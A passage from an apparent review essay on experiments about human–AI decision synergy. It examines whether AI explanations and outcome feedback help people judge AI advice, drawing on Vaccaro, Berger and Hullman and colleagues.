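Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to synergy, and they suggest that researchers give them less attention. Their evidence on this point is weaker than Haag's. They compared experiments that used explanations with separate experiments that did not, and these also differed in their tasks, systems and participants, whereas Haag compared groups within the same study. In the preprint of their paper, Vaccaro and colleagues add that the effect of explanations may depend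 on other features, such as the type of AI, and that there were too few studies to detect this.

The participants included doctors, students and crowdworkers, so this average does not describe novices specifically either. The type of participant made no significant difference. How a person compared with the particular system mattered a great deal, but a broad category such as "expert" is a poor guide to that.

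### Outcome feedback and learning

A participant judging loan applications cannot discover that the system misjudges old late payments if she never learns which applicants repaid. If she learned the outcome after each case, she might notice that the advice was often wrong when the explanation showed a long bar for late payments and those payments were old. The explanation would identify a possible cause of the mistakes, and the outcomes would show her when it made the advice wrong. After enough cases, she could reject that kind of advice and accept the rest.

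Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that most experiments prevent this kind of learning and so underestimate how well people could use advice. They found that only 10 of the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' review included conditions where participants received outcome feedback during the main task. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback.

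The table compares how well the person and system did together with how well the better of the two did alone. The intervals are Bayesian, so each has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model's assumptions are right.

| | Without outcome feedback | With outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Results with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

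With explanations but no feedback, people using AI advice clearly did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. With both explanations and feedback, the estimate is positive, but its interval includes zero, so it does not establish synergy. There is stronger evidence that feedback made a difference when people had explanations, with an estimated difference of 0.60 and a 97% probability that it is above zero. Berger and colleagues found no evidence that feedback mattered when people had no explanations.

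Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the system is. This hypothesis is reasonable, but none of the 74 papers had tested it by randomly giving feedback to some participants and not others. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose different tasks, longer sessions or better-matched systems. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, adjusting one at a time for the characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had examined, and the direction of the results stayed the same. This makes some other causes less likely, but the results could still be due to characteristics that nobody recorded or to several acting together.

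The positive estimate also rests on only 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback. According to Berger and colleagues' supplement, only four of the ten papers included explanations, among them the papers by Alufaisan and colleagues and by Bansal and colleagues.

Neither study fits the hypothesis neatly. Alufaisan and colleagues' participants had explanations and feedback after every case, yet only 4 of 100 outperformed the system. In Bansal and colleagues' study, the system was about as accurate as the participants, at least on the law-school questions, which makes synergy much easier to achieve with or without feedback. Adjusting for whether the person or the system was more accurate would not remove this advantage, because it does not account for how close their accuracy was.

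The supplement describes a third paper on the list, by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, as an image-labelling study, but its experiment used logic questions. Participants saw correct answers only in a tutorial between the two rounds, which only half of them took. Either the reference is wrong or the study does not belong with those that gave feedback throughout the task.

However, the analysis may underestimate what people can learn. Most of the papers report average accuracy over the whole session, so early cases, before anyone has learned anything, dilute any improvement in later ones. Berger and colleagues found three datasets that recorded every case in order. In these, people learned to follow a better system more closely as the session went on, but only when they had useful information for judging its advice.

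Even accurate feedback may teach participants the wrong lesson. If loan defaults depend largely on later illness or job loss, the outcome often won't reflect how good the advice was. Feedback in an experiment also arrives within seconds, while a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. A benefit found in an experiment might therefore not carry over to decisions with slow or uncertain outcomes.

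An experiment could settle much of this by randomly assigning people to get AI advice with or without explanations, and with or without feedback. If Berger and colleagues are right, explanations should improve accuracy more in the groups with feedback. The sessions would have to be long enough for people to see the same kind of mistake several times. In 30 cases with a 20% error rate, a participant sees only about 6 mistakes, which may have different causes.

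### What an ideal decision-maker could have done

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Underspecified human decision experiments considered harmful*. As Berger and colleagues summarise it, many experiments give participants too little information for even an ideal decision-maker to identify the right response. If so, researchers cannot treat a wrong response as evidence that people reason badly.

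In the hotel-review experiment, for example, participants did not know how accurate the model usually was or that half of the advice they would see was wrong, and they got no outcome feedback. A rational participant who could not judge the reviews herself would have had no basis for deciding how much advice to accept. Accepting all of it would have been sensible at the model's usual accuracy, but on the cases she saw it would have been no better than guessing.

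The objection weakens claims that people are biased towards or against AI advice. Overreliance is still an accurate count of how often people followed wrong advice, but calling it a failure of judgement assumes that they could have known the advice was wrong. The objection also weakens the claim that people cannot achieve synergy with AI, since Vaccaro and colleagues' average may partly reflect information that researchers withheld from participants.

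The missing information is less of a problem for Haag's comparison between explained and AI-only advice. Both groups in each study usually lacked the same information, so the difference between them still measures what the explanation added under those conditions. It does not measure what explanations would add for people who knew how often the system was wrong, how common each outcome was, and the consequences of each kind of mistake. Such people might use an explanation better because they would know how strong a sign of error has to be before they should overrule the system. They might also need it less, because they could already follow a sensible rule, such as accepting all advice from a system far more accurate than they are.
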